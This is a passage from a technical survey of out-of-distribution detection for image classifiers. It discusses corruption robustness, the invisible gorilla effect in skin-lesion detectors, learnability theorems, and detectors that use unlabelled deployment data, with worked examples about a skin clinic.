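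Mirzaei and colleagues propose creating artificial novel examples as a remedy. They distort only the part of each familiar image that matters most to a pretrained network, so the original and the distorted copy share a style. They also vary the colours of both. A detector that learns to separate the two sets can't rely on style. Their detector averaged 0.88 in the training style and 0.77 in the other, a smaller loss but still a substantial one.

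Detectors that compare new inputs with stored information about the training data can fail badly when images are corrupted. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (March 2026), Lee, Yang and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, to both familiar ImageNet photographs and novel ones. Eleven of the existing detectors they tested use stored information from the training set, such as class means. The average AUROC of these eleven fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.51 on corrupted ones, which is close to chance. The average for eight others, which store nothing from the training set, fell only from 0.82 to 0.77.

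Some detectors did much worse than chance, even though the average was 0.51. The Mahalanobis score, computed from a single layer, fell from 0.81 to 0.26. Its class means and covariance matrix described clean photographs, and corrupted photographs of familiar classes were further from those means than corrupted photographs of novel classes were.

On CIFAR-100, stored information made less difference. Almost all existing detectors of both kinds had AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.7 on corrupted images. OODD, which stores familiar features from training but keeps updating a collection of novel ones, had the highest AUROC of all, at 0.84.

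*Renormaly* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, argues that most recent methods for handling distribution shift retrain the network to ignore irrelevant changes but never directly correct the mismatch between new images and the stored representation of normal ones.

### Following the shift with two moving prototypes

The method that Lee, Yang and colleagues propose, DART, replaces the stored reference with one that moves. It keeps two prototypes, which are estimates of the average features of familiar inputs and of novel inputs under current conditions. If d_fam and d_nov are an input's distances from the two prototypes, its novelty score is

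s_DART(x) = d_fam / (d_fam + d_nov)

An input at distance 2 from the familiar prototype and 6 from the novel one scores 0.25. DART receives inputs in batches without labels, and works as follows:

1. It scores the first batch by the classifier's confidence (MSP) and splits the batch in two at the point that best separates high scores from low ones. The average features of the two groups become the first prototypes.
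2. It scores each later batch by distance from the current prototypes, splits it in the same way and discards inputs unusually far from their prototype.
3. It averages the features of each remaining group and moves each prototype a fifth of the way towards the new average.

Every tenth batch, DART uses the confidence scores again to check whether the prototypes have changed places, and swaps them back if they have. It does all this at several layers of the network and averages the scores, because blur and noise damage different layers.

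DART reached an average AUROC of 0.891 on corrupted ImageNet photographs, 9.04 points above the best existing detector, and 0.961 on clean ones, a gain of 5.10 points. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, however, its AUROC of 0.777 was below OODD's.

These gains depend on several assumptions about the stream of inputs, including that each batch contains enough novel inputs to form a group. In the main tests, half of every batch was novel. When the novel share fell to 10% in a separate test, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.70. Starting with five balanced batches and then updating more slowly raised it back to 0.96, and to 0.89 with a novel share of 1%. But a clinic that has just installed its detector can't rely on this fix, because half of its first few hundred patients would need to have an unknown condition. DART also always splits the first batch in two, so it creates a "novel" prototype even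 if every input in that batch is familiar.

The novel inputs must also resemble one another. DART handled novel images from two sources at once, but its AUROC fell to 0.68 when they came from all five.

Finally, the shift must affect familiar and novel inputs in the same way. When familiar images had the most severe corruption and novel ones had a milder level, the AUROC fell below 0.004, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. Lee, Yang and colleagues suspect that the heavily corrupted familiar images received lower confidence than the novel ones, so the check for swapped prototypes also failed. They consider such a difference in corruption unlikely when all inputs come from the same environment. That is reasonable for a car driving into fog, but less so for a clinic that gets photos of moles from patients' phones and photos of rashes from a hospital camera.

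### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

Detectors also respond unevenly to different changes in a familiar input. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, using photographs without ink marks or colour charts. They then tested whether detectors flagged photographs that contained these objects, and grouped the photographs by the object's colour. The full study covered 40 detectors with 3,795 settings across skin, X-ray and factory images.

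Most detectors were better at detecting objects that resembled the lesion, which is the opposite of what we might expect. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which is close to the colour of a lesion, than for black ink. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

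Since red and black marks might differ in other ways, Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts, and the effect remained for most detectors. They also added small squares to chest X-rays used to train classifiers to identify enlarged hearts. Hearts are bright in X-rays, and the Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones. After they darkened the hearts and retrained the classifiers, the score detected dark squares better. This is good evidence that the classifier's task causes the effect.

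On the real skin photographs, detectors that use the network's internal features lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC for objects unlike the lesion, while those that use its output or last features lost 1.5 points. This is probably because changes in an object's colour tended to lie in directions where familiar inputs vary a lot, and scores such as Mahalanobis give little weight to those directions. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, because the gap for most feature-based detectors was much wider for ink than for colour charts, and only 22 of the photographs had red ink alone.

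Training with random colour changes didn't reliably help, and a strong version lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several detectors. The researchers identified these directions using colour charts and tested the fix on ink, so it carried over from one kind of object to another. But finding the directions required examples of objects in different colours, so a designer with only old data could not have built the fix.

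The misses matter because the classifier's accuracy fell by 20 points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 points on those with black ink. But ink beside a mole doesn't change its class, so a full-spectrum benchmark would count flagging the photograph as a false alarm, while Anthony and colleagues count it as a success.

### Should a detector flag a shifted familiar input?

Yang and colleagues argue that a detector should not treat every covariate shift as a sign of novelty, because doing so contradicts machine learning's main goal of generalising beyond the training data. Li and colleagues add that designers build image networks to ignore many such changes. A convolutional network, for instance, responds in much the same way wherever an object appears in the picture. They suggest that many users would rather have a correct answer than a flag when the shift is mild.

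Anthony and colleagues reply that some shifts make it impossible to determine the correct answer from the input. If ink covers the edge of a mole, the photograph may no longer contain the information needed to judge it, even though the possible labels haven't changed. The classifier may still name the right label by luck, but a doctor should not rely on it. In their view, a detector should flag such an input whether or not the classifier is right.

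Under a middle position, whether a covariate-shifted input counts as familiar depends on the classifier. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, distinguishes new-class detection, which treats all covariate-shifted inputs as familiar, from failure detection, which treats only those the classifier labels correctly as familiar. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a similar criterion by Averly and Chao that covers both new classes and shifted inputs and depends on the particular model's predictions.

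To see how much the choice matters, suppose the clinic receives 100 photographs of moles with ink marks. The classifier labels 70 correctly and 30 wrongly. The detector flags 40 photographs, 25 that were labelled wrongly and 15 that were labelled correctly.

| Inputs the detector should flag | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes only | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Every shifted input | 40 | 0 | 60 |
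| Inputs the classifier labels wrongly | 25 | 15 | 5 |

The detector's behaviour is the same in every row. A detector that ignored ink completely would be perfect by the first row's standard and useless by the second's. The argument about unanswerable photographs would need a fourth row. The labels alone aren't enough to fill it in, so an expert would have to decide for each photograph whether the ink hides too much.

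Researchers still disagree on whether a detector should flag familiar classes depicted in unusual ways. ImageNet-R is a collection of drawings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) both treat its images as inputs to flag. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a test that treats them as familiar. A higher AUROC on ImageNet-R therefore means that a detector is better at flagging unusual depictions in the first two papers, but better at accepting them in the third.

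The failure-detection rule has the advantage of penalising a detector only for mistakes that affect the classifier's answers. But it makes the definition of novelty depend on one classifier. If the clinic installs a better classifier that labels 90 of the 100 inked moles correctly, many flags that used to be correct become false alarms, even though the detector and the photographs are the same. The rule also counts it as a mistake to flag an unreadable photograph if the classifier happens to guess the right label.

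For a detector meant to find new classes, it makes more sense to count the inked mole as familiar and to check separately whether a photograph is usable. The clinic would retake an unreadable photograph but send a patient with an unknown rash to a dermatologist. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that researchers must treat new classes and covariate shifts as separate detection targets.

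## Can a detector be learned from familiar data alone?

In general, a detector cannot be learned reliably from familiar data alone. Without an assumption about where novel inputs can lie, no amount of familiar data can guarantee a low error rate, even if the familiar inputs never change after deployment. Some assumptions make a guarantee possible, but it may require more data than anyone could collect.

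### Probably approximately correct

A learner is any procedure that turns training data into a rule. Learning theory studies what can be guaranteed about that rule before the data is seen. The rule may be imperfect because a finite sample leaves things out, and it will sometimes be bad because a sample is occasionally misleading. A *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee allows for both. With probability at least 1−δ, the rule's error is at most ε above that of the best available rule. If ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, at least 99% of training sets lead to a rule within five percentage points of the best.

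In ordinary two-class classification, the learner sees labelled examples of both classes. A PAC guarantee then exists exactly when the available rules have a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of points that the rules can split in every possible way. For example, rules like "accept every number above t" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can accept or reject any single number but can't accept the smaller of two numbers and reject the larger.

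A novelty detector's learner sees only familiar inputs, but its error counts both kinds. Theorists call this error the risk:

risk = (1−π) × (false alarm rate) + π × (share of novel inputs missed)

A detector that never flags anything has a risk of π, and one that flags everything has a risk of 1−π.

A "world" is a familiar distribution paired with a novel one. The set of possible worlds is known, but the actual one is not. Detection is learnable if a single learner meets the PAC guarantee in every possible world.

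### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose inputs are numbers, familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all deployment inputs are novel. In world A, the novel inputs are spread evenly over the lower half of that range, and in world B, over the upper half. The best detector for world A flags everything in the lower half. It catches every novel input but also flags half of the familiar ones, so its risk is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The best detector for world B flags everything in the upper half and has the same risk.

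The learner can't tell which detector to choose, because the training data contain only familiar inputs and these look the same in both worlds. If it flags a fraction a of the lower half and a fraction b of the upper half, its risks are

world A: 0.5 − 0.25a + 0.25b

world B: 0.5 + 0.25a − 0.25b

The two risks add up to 1 no matter how much familiar data is available, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more, which is twice the best possible risk.

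Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their conference paper of 2022, prove impossibility in a slightly different way. Their learner doesn't know π either, so a single detector must do well whatever the novel share turns out to be. For a detector that only separates familiar from novel inputs, this leads to a necessary condition. In every possible world and for every π,

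lowest risk = (1−π) × (lowest false alarm rate) + π × (lowest miss rate)

The left side uses one detector for both kinds of input, while the right side may use a different detector for each. The two sides are equal only if a single detector can be about as good as possible on both kinds at once. In world A, the left side, which is the lowest risk a single detector can achieve, is 0.25, but the right side is 0 because a detector that never flags has no false alarms and one that always flags has no misses.

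Such overlap between familiar and novel inputs makes the general problem impossible. Fang and colleagues prove that if familiar and novel data can follow any distributions, detection is not learnable for any class that contains at least two different detectors.

Even when familiar and novel data don't overlap, detection is unlearnable if the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension, if for every point at least one detector in the class flags it, and if there is no limit on how many points a detector in the class can accept. Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet these conditions. A finite VC dimension is enough to make ordinary classification learnable, but it doesn't guarantee that detection is learnable. Similar results hold when performance is measured by AUROC instead of risk.

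### Cases in which learning is possible

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable in several restricted cases. In one, the number of possible inputs is finite, familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, and the detector is chosen from a class that contains every possible detector except perhaps the one that flags everything. The number of possible digital photographs is technically finite, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels per colour, can take 256^150,528 values, so the result gives no useful sample size.

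Some detectors score inputs by a neural network's softmax confidence or energy. When familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, some network size makes detection with these scores learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The paper that proves this describes it as theoretical support for the scores. The support is weak, because the theorem allows a learner to choose the network's weights for detection, whereas designers train them to classify.

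In a second case, there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions. If the familiar data must come from one of ten known distributions, for example, the learner can identify which one from a large enough sample and return a detector prepared for it. This works exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single detector is nearly as good as possible on both the familiar inputs and every novel distribution that could accompany them. The theorem also requires a bounded input space. Fang and colleagues consider this case realistic because researchers have only finitely many datasets, but a skin clinic's photographs do not come from a known list of distributions.

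The third case assumes that *familiar and novel inputs together fill a known region*. An even mixture of the two must have a density between 1/b and b throughout the region, for some constant b, and some detector in a class of limited complexity must make no errors. Any part of the region that familiar inputs never reach must then contain novel ones, so a lack of familiar data in one part is evidence that inputs there are novel. The learner can therefore look for a detector that accepts all the familiar data and as little of the rest of the region as possible.

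A designer can also supply such information with a second dataset. In the worst case, examples of one class alone are not enough to learn even a half-plane. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, therefore also give the learner samples from a reference distribution that covers the places where deployment inputs can lie. In the simplest version, no region may be more than 1/σ times as probable at deployment as in the reference distribution, for a known σ. Every class with a finite VC dimension is then learnable. For the clinic, the reference could be a large collection of unlabelled skin photographs, but it would have to include the kinds of rash that the clinic later sees.

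### Why separate regions are not enough

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask how much becomes possible with a weaker guarantee. Under a *uniform* guarantee, one sample size is enough in every possible world, so the clinic would know before it started that, say, 20,000 photographs were enough. Under a *non-uniform* guarantee, the sample size may depend on the world, but the learner must eventually stop and return a good detector. The clinic would then collect photographs until the learner stopped, without knowing in advance when that would be.

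They show that even a non-uniform guarantee is impossible if we assume only that familiar and novel inputs have disjoint *supports*, which are roughly the regions where each kind of input can fall.

The proof starts with familiar inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. It then removes a tiny interval from this range, moves that interval's probability to a distant point, and places all novel inputs at a single point y inside the gap. If the gap covers a millionth of the range, 10,000 inputs drawn from the original even spread have a 99% chance of all falling outside it. The familiar data therefore usually look the same with or without the gap.

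The gap could be anywhere, so every number between 0 and 1 might be y. If the learner accepts y with probability p, its risk in that world is at least πp. To keep its risk to λ in every world, it can therefore accept each number with a probability of at most about λ/π. But in the world without a gap all these numbers are familiar, so the false alarm rate there is at least 1 − λ/π. This gives

λ ≥ (1−π)(1 − λ/π), which simplifies to λ ≥ π(1−π)

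If 1% of inputs are novel, the lower bound on risk is 0.0099. Never flagging anything gives a risk of 0.01, so in the worst case a detector is hardly better than none. In the clinic, the gap corresponds to a kind of photograph so rare that the old data would probably not include it. The learner then has no basis for deciding whether such a photograph is familiar but rare, or new.

The result also disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues, as Garov and Chaudhuri state it. The conjecture was that detection is learnable if the class has a finite VC dimension and contains, for each world, a detector that is nearly the best on both familiar and novel inputs. The counterexample uses a class with a VC dimension of 1, in which each detector accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) considers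 a similar class, whose rules accept either everything or everything except one point. It finds that a learner that must never accept a wrong point can't learn this class from accepted examples, even if it can also ask about points of its choice.

### Accepting only what must be familiar

Garov and Chaudhuri propose a general learner for the remaining cases. It considers every world that could have produced the old data, and its detector accepts an input only if none of those worlds could produce it as a novel input. Since the true world is among them, the detector never misses a novel input, though it can raise false alarms.

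The number of false alarms depends on the assumptions. If we assume only that familiar and novel inputs have disjoint supports, any input absent from the old data might be novel, so the learner accepts only exact copies of old inputs. If inputs are numbers and we also know that the familiar ones fill a single interval, everything between the smallest and largest old inputs must be familiar. With 99 old inputs from a continuous distribution, a detector that accepts only this range flags 2% of familiar inputs on average, because a new familiar input is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking, and only the first and last lie outside the range.

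In two or more dimensions, the counterpart of an interval is a convex shape, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The learner accepts the smallest convex shape around the old data. This fails if nearly all familiar inputs lie on the edge of a disc, because the accepted shape is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so almost every new familiar input falls outside it. If we require the familiar distribution to have a density, the edge itself has probability zero, and the polygon covers nearly all familiar inputs once the sample is large enough. But the inputs can still be concentrated arbitrarily close to the edge, so no single sample size works for every such distribution.

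The table gives the results of Garov and Chaudhuri. All rows assume disjoint supports.

| Further assumption | Non-uniform guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes if the familiar support has a known maximum width, otherwise no |
| Familiar or novel density is smooth | Yes | Yes if the familiar support has a known maximum width, otherwise no |
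| Familiar support is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| Familiar support is convex and familiar inputs have a density (two or more dimensions) | Yes | No, even with a known maximum width |

A density f is "smooth" if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ for known constants C and γ. Smoothness substitutes for a gap. For example, the familiar density is zero wherever novel inputs lie and can only rise gradually from there, so few familiar inputs are close to novel ones.

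The amount of data required doesn't have to be known in advance. If the learner's only errors are false alarms, it can estimate their rate on held-out familiar inputs and stop once the rate is low enough.

Similar learners are much older than the literature on novelty detection. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) note in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* that detection with two classes can be viewed as learning from examples of one class. The classical learner for that problem accepts an input only if every rule consistent with the examples accepts it. This learner works exactly when the class of finite intersections of rules has a finite VC dimension. Half-planes fail this test because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides.

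In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) study learners that must return a rule from the class being learned and may not use randomness. For one class of rules, the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor disprove that such a learner exists. The result doesn't affect detectors, since a designer can use randomness and any rule.

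### No free lunch

Many negative results for uniform guarantees follow from what Garov and Chaudhuri call a no-free-lunch theorem for detection. Suppose there are 3,000 kinds of photograph, of which 2,000 are familiar and 1,000 are novel, and any division into these groups is possible. All kinds within a group are equally common. A learner with 1,000 familiar photographs has seen at most 1,000 familiar kinds, so at least 1,000 remain unseen, and the learner cannot distinguish them from the 1,000 novel kinds.

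If the detector flags every unseen kind, its false alarm rate is at least 50% and its risk is at least (1−π)/2. If it accepts every unseen kind, it misses every novel input and its risk is at least π. By the theorem, no learner can keep its expected risk below the smaller of these two risk bounds in every such world. The same limit applies to larger samples when there are more kinds.

A uniform guarantee needs a limit on the width of the familiar support as well as a distance of τ between the familiar and novel supports. Without that limit, a line has room for any number of points at 2τ, 4τ, 6τ and so on, and these can be familiar or novel in any pattern.

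### How the data needed grow with dimension

When the supports are more than τ apart, any input within τ of an old input is safe to accept. The detector flags an input if its nearest neighbour in the old data is more than τ away. It misses no novel inputs, so we only need to determine how many old inputs it needs to keep false alarms rare.

Garov and Chaudhuri count cells to determine whether a detector can be learned from familiar data alone. Suppose that inputs have n dimensions and that no two familiar inputs are more than R apart.

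1. Cover the space around one familiar input, out to distance R, with small cubes of side τ/√n. The diagonal of each cube is τ, and the number of cubes, M, is less than (2√n·R/τ)^n.
2. If a cube contains an old input, the detector accepts the whole cube, because no point in it is more than τ away.
3. Ignore cubes that contain less than ε/M of the familiar probability. Together they add at most ε to the false alarm rate.
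4. Each remaining cube escapes all N old inputs with a probability of at most exp(−εN/M). The probability that any of them does so is at most M·exp(−εN/M).

To make that probability at most δ, it is enough to have

N = (M/ε) · ln(M/δ)

The table shows the result when R is 10τ and both ε and δ are 0.05, using the upper limit for M.

| Dimensions | Cubes | Old inputs that are enough |
|---|---|---|
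| 1 | 20 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 800 | 155,000 |
| 3 | 42,000 | 11 million |
| 10 | 10^18 | 9 × 10^20 |

These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary. The no-free-lunch theorem shows, however, that the number of inputs needed must grow rapidly with dimension. In ten dimensions, a region 10τ wide can hold at least 5^10 (about 9.8 million) points more than τ apart. Any of them could be familiar or novel, so even three million old inputs can't guarantee an expected risk below the smaller of π and (1−π)/2.

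Real inputs are unlikely to fill the space so evenly, and only the cubes that familiar inputs occupy matter to the argument. If there are 1,000 such cubes, about 200,000 old inputs are enough, however many dimensions the space has. This may partly explain why nearest-neighbour detectors can work on the features of a large network.

### What the theorems mean for a real detector

Good benchmark scores are compatible with the impossibility theorems. The theorems apply to learners that must succeed in every possible world, including the worst one for them, whereas nobody chooses benchmark datasets to defeat a particular detector. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods succeed because real data have favourable properties and because benchmarks resemble average cases more than worst ones. This explanation is plausible, but they leave the average case to future work.

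Fang and colleagues relate their theorems to two types of benchmark. In the first, the familiar inputs are handwritten digits and the novel ones are photographs of objects. One can reasonably assume a clear distance between the two, and detection is learnable under suitable conditions. In the second, both sets contain similar photographs, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the distributions may overlap. They say it is an open question whether detection is feasible in such cases.

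For the same reasons, a good benchmark score does not guarantee that a detector will work on every kind of novel input that could arrive, because the benchmark tests only the novel inputs its designers chose. The clinic can check its false alarm rate on held-back photographs of moles, but it cannot use mole photographs, however many it has, to establish that every future rash will be more than τ away from them. If some rashes are closer, the detector may accept them, and the clinic could not discover this from the mole photographs.

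The separation must also hold in the space where the detector measures distance. A nearest-neighbour detector using the features of the network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks could not separate dogs from cats, however many cat images it was given.

Both sets of theorems also assume that the familiar inputs keep the same distribution after deployment. If that distribution shifts, the nearest-neighbour detector still flags every novel input that lies more than τ from the old data. But its guarantee about false alarms no longer holds, because it will also flag a phone photograph of a mole if no old photograph is within τ of it.

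Garov and Chaudhuri propose getting around the negative results by giving the learner a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs. In the two-world example, a small batch would be enough to tell the worlds apart, since 75% of deployment inputs fall in the lower half of the range in world A and only 25% in world B. This works only if the familiar inputs stay evenly spread, because a shift among them could produce the same percentages.

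## What do unlabelled deployment data add when familiar inputs stay the same?

If familiar inputs keep the same distribution after deployment (P_T0 = P_S), any difference between the old data and the deployment data must come from novel inputs. A designer can therefore build a good detector by training it to tell the two samples apart, without any labelled novel examples. Guaranteeing that the detector will catch, say, 95% of novel inputs is harder, because the guarantee depends on the novel share π, which may be impossible to determine from unlabelled data.

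### Flagging as much deployment data as possible

*Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009) and *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) reduce the problem to a classical statistical test. The designer fixes a permitted false alarm rate α, then chooses the detector that flags the most deployment data among those that flag at most a share α of the old data.

A detector with false alarm rate F and detection rate D flags this share of the deployment data:

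(1−π)F + πD

If two detectors have the same F, the one that flags more of the deployment data must have the higher D. Suppose 10% of the skin clinic's new photographs show rashes, and two detectors each flag 5% of the old photographs. One flags 12% of the new photographs and the other 9%. Flags on familiar photographs make up 4.5 percentage points of each figure, so the first detector catches 75% of the rashes and the second 45%. The clinic can tell that the first is better without knowing π, as long as π is above zero.

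The same reasoning gives the best score. Dividing the density of the deployment data by that of the old data gives

p_T(x) / p_S(x) = (1−π) + π · p_T1(x) / p_S(x)

The designer can estimate the left side, p_T/p_S, from the two samples. It increases with the likelihood ratio on the right, so the two rank inputs in the same order. Since the likelihood ratio is the best possible score, a threshold on p_T/p_S gives the highest possible detection rate for any permitted false alarm rate, whatever the novel inputs look like.

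Unlabelled data help most when novel inputs fall where familiar inputs are common. Each of these novel inputs looks ordinary on its own, but many of them make that region denser in the deployment data than in the old data. Scott and Blanchard compared a detector that used unlabelled data with one that used only old data. On "splice", a benchmark of DNA sequences where the two classes overlap considerably, the AUROC was 0.95 with unlabelled data and 0.42 without. On "banana", where the classes are well separated, unlabelled data raised the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.93. In both tests, half of the unlabelled inputs were novel. In a third test with 10% novel inputs, the AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.89.

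Missed flags lower the detection rate more when novel inputs are rare. Suppose a detector stays within the permitted false alarm rate but flags one percentage point less of the deployment data than the best detector would. Its detection rate can then be 5 points below the best if π is 0.2, and 50 points below if π is 0.02, because the shortfall is divided by π. Blanchard and colleagues use this relationship to bound the error for finite samples. *Semi-supervised multiple testing* (2021) notes that their guarantee on the share of flags that are wrong includes an error term, and offers a procedure without one.

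If π is zero, the deployment data contain no novelties, so the two samples come from the same distribution and the detector does no better than chance. Blanchard and colleagues suggest adding a few artificial inputs, spread evenly over the input space, to the deployment data. The detector then learns to flag regions where old data are sparse, even without real novelties, and the artificial inputs have little effect when there are enough real ones.

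### Why π cannot be read off the data

Suppose that 10% of the clinic's new photographs show rashes, but half of the rash photographs look exactly like familiar ones. In other words, that half follows the distribution P_S, and the other half follows some distribution Q. Then

P_T = 0.9 P_S + 0.1 (0.5 P_S + 0.5 Q) = 0.95 P_S + 0.05 Q

The deployment data have the same distribution as data from a clinic where 5% of photographs show rashes and those photographs follow the distribution Q, so even infinite samples wouldn't let us distinguish the two clinics.

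The same detector can still have very different detection rates in the two clinics. If it flags 5% of familiar photographs and 80% of those from Q, it catches 80% of the rashes in the second clinic but only 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 80% = 42.5% in the first. It may still be the best possible detector for both clinics at a 5% false alarm rate. A designer who doesn't know π can therefore find the best detector but can't calculate its detection rate.

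To make π identifiable, Blanchard and colleagues assume that novel inputs are *irreducible*. This means that we can't write their distribution as a blend that includes some of the familiar distribution:

P_T1 = γP_S + (1−γ)Q, with γ > 0

The rashes in the first clinic do not satisfy this rule, with γ = 0.5. Irreducibility allows familiar and novel inputs to overlap, but it requires places where novel inputs are vanishingly rare compared with familiar ones. Under this assumption, π is the smallest novel share that could explain the deployment data. Without it, that share is only a lower limit on π.

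A designer can estimate the limit by counting the inputs that a detector accepts. If the detector accepts a share a_S of the old data, familiar inputs alone make it accept at least (1−π)a_S of the deployment data. If it accepts a_T of the deployment data in total, then

π ≥ 1 − a_T / a_S

For example, if the detector accepts 40% of old photographs and 37% of new ones, at least 7.5% of the new ones are novel. This minimum is the exact share if the detector accepts no novel inputs. To accept almost none, the detector often has to accept only the few most familiar-looking inputs, and a small sampling error then changes the ratio of the two acceptance rates a lot. *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2016) notes that such estimates are often unstable when inputs have many dimensions.

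Blanchard and colleagues add a margin for sampling error to obtain a lower confidence bound on π that holds for any distributions. If the bound is above zero, the designer can conclude with the chosen confidence that novel inputs have arrived. But Blanchard and colleagues also prove that no useful upper bound holds for all distributions, except in special cases such as a finite set of possible inputs. Assuming irreducibility doesn't help, because irreducible novel inputs can still be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from familiar ones. So the clinic may be able to use unlabelled photographs to show that novel inputs have arrived, but not to rule them out.

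### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning studies the same problem. The learner has examples of one class, the positives, and an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. In novelty detection, the old data are the positives and the deployment data are the mixture. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, explain that most work assumes the labelled positives are *selected completely at random*, meaning they follow the same distribution as the positives in the mixture. For a novelty detector, this assumption is P_T0 = P_S. It fails if the clinic's old photographs of moles came from one camera and its new ones come from several.

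If some rule in the available class makes no errors, the learner doesn't need π. It can choose, among the rules that accept all the old data, the one that accepts the fewest deployment inputs. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) restates a theorem from 2002 about this learner. For rules with VC dimension d, its error is at most ε with probability at least 1−δ if each sample contains at least

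M · (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

inputs, where M is a constant. A finite VC dimension is therefore enough here, though it was not enough when the learner had only familiar data.

When no rule is perfect, it matters whether the learner knows π, the share of inputs that are novel. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that when π is below one half, a learner that doesn't know it can guarantee an error close to (1−π)/π times that of the best rule, but no smaller multiple. If 10% of inputs are novel and the best rule has an error of 1%, the guaranteed error is about 9%, compared with 10% for a detector that never flags anything.

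In practice, designers often train a domain discriminator, a classifier that tells old data from deployment data, and combine it with an estimate of π. Suppose the two samples are the same size and g(x) is the discriminator's probability that x comes from the deployment data. If that probability is accurate, then p_S/p_T = (1−g)/g, and

P(novel | x) = 1 − (1−π)(1−g(x)) / g(x)

If 10% of deployment inputs are novel (π = 0.1), an input with a discriminator score of g = 0.5 has a 10% chance of being novel, and one with g = 0.75 has a 70% chance. A discriminator responds to any difference between the samples, so if familiar inputs also change (background shift), it learns to flag those changes too.

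Large networks create another problem, because they can memorise which inputs came from the deployment sample, including the familiar ones. Correcting the training loss for familiar inputs doesn't fully prevent this. Let ℓ_fam(x) be the loss if x is familiar and ℓ_nov(x) the loss if it is novel. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in the terms used here is

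risk = (1−π) · E_S[ℓ_fam − ℓ_nov] + E_T[ℓ_nov]

where E_S and E_T are averages over the old and deployment data. The last term treats every deployment input as novel, and the −ℓ_nov term removes the part due to familiar inputs. The formula is exact for the true distributions. But a network that memorises both samples makes E_T[ℓ_nov] and E_S[ℓ_fam] almost zero while E_S[ℓ_nov] grows without limit, so the estimated risk becomes negative. Several methods therefore prevent the estimate from falling below zero.

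### Promising a detection rate

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, start from a guaranteed detection rate instead of a maximum false alarm rate. Their example is a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples, which will contain species missing from its training data. Scientists want the system to flag 95% of the insects from the missing species, and may have a reasonable idea of how common these insects are.

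The method works with any detector that gives each input a score. Let C_S(t), C_T(t) and C_1(t) be the shares of old, deployment and novel inputs that score at most t. Since the deployment data are a mixture,

C_T(t) = (1−π) C_S(t) + π C_1(t)

and therefore

C_1(t) = (C_T(t) − (1−π) C_S(t)) / π

C_1(t) is the share of novel inputs that the detector misses at threshold t. The designer can estimate it without a labelled novel example:

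1. Score a clean sample of familiar inputs and a sample of deployment data. The clean inputs need scores from a model that did not train on them.
2. At each possible threshold, count the share of each sample that scores at or below it.
3. Use the formula to estimate the share of novel inputs missed at each threshold.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which this estimate is at most q, for example 5%.

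Suppose 10% of deployment inputs are novel (π = 0.1), and that 95% of old inputs and 86% of deployment inputs score at most t. The estimated share of novel inputs missed is (0.86 − 0.9 × 0.95) / 0.1 = 5%, so the threshold meets the target, and its false alarm rate is 5%. But if the 86% had been measured as 86.5%, the estimate would have been 10%, because dividing by π multiplies the half-point error by ten.

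This magnification determines how much data the guarantee requires. With n inputs in each sample, the detector catches at least 1 − q − ε of novel inputs with probability at least 1−δ if

n > ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1−δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2−π)/π)²

The table gives the result for ε = δ = 0.05. With q = 0.05, this promises a detection rate of at least 90%.

| Novel share π | Inputs needed in each sample | Novel inputs expected among them |
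|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,900 | 3,900 |
| 0.2 | 71,000 | 14,000 |
| 0.1 | 315,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.02 | 8.6 million | 171,000 |

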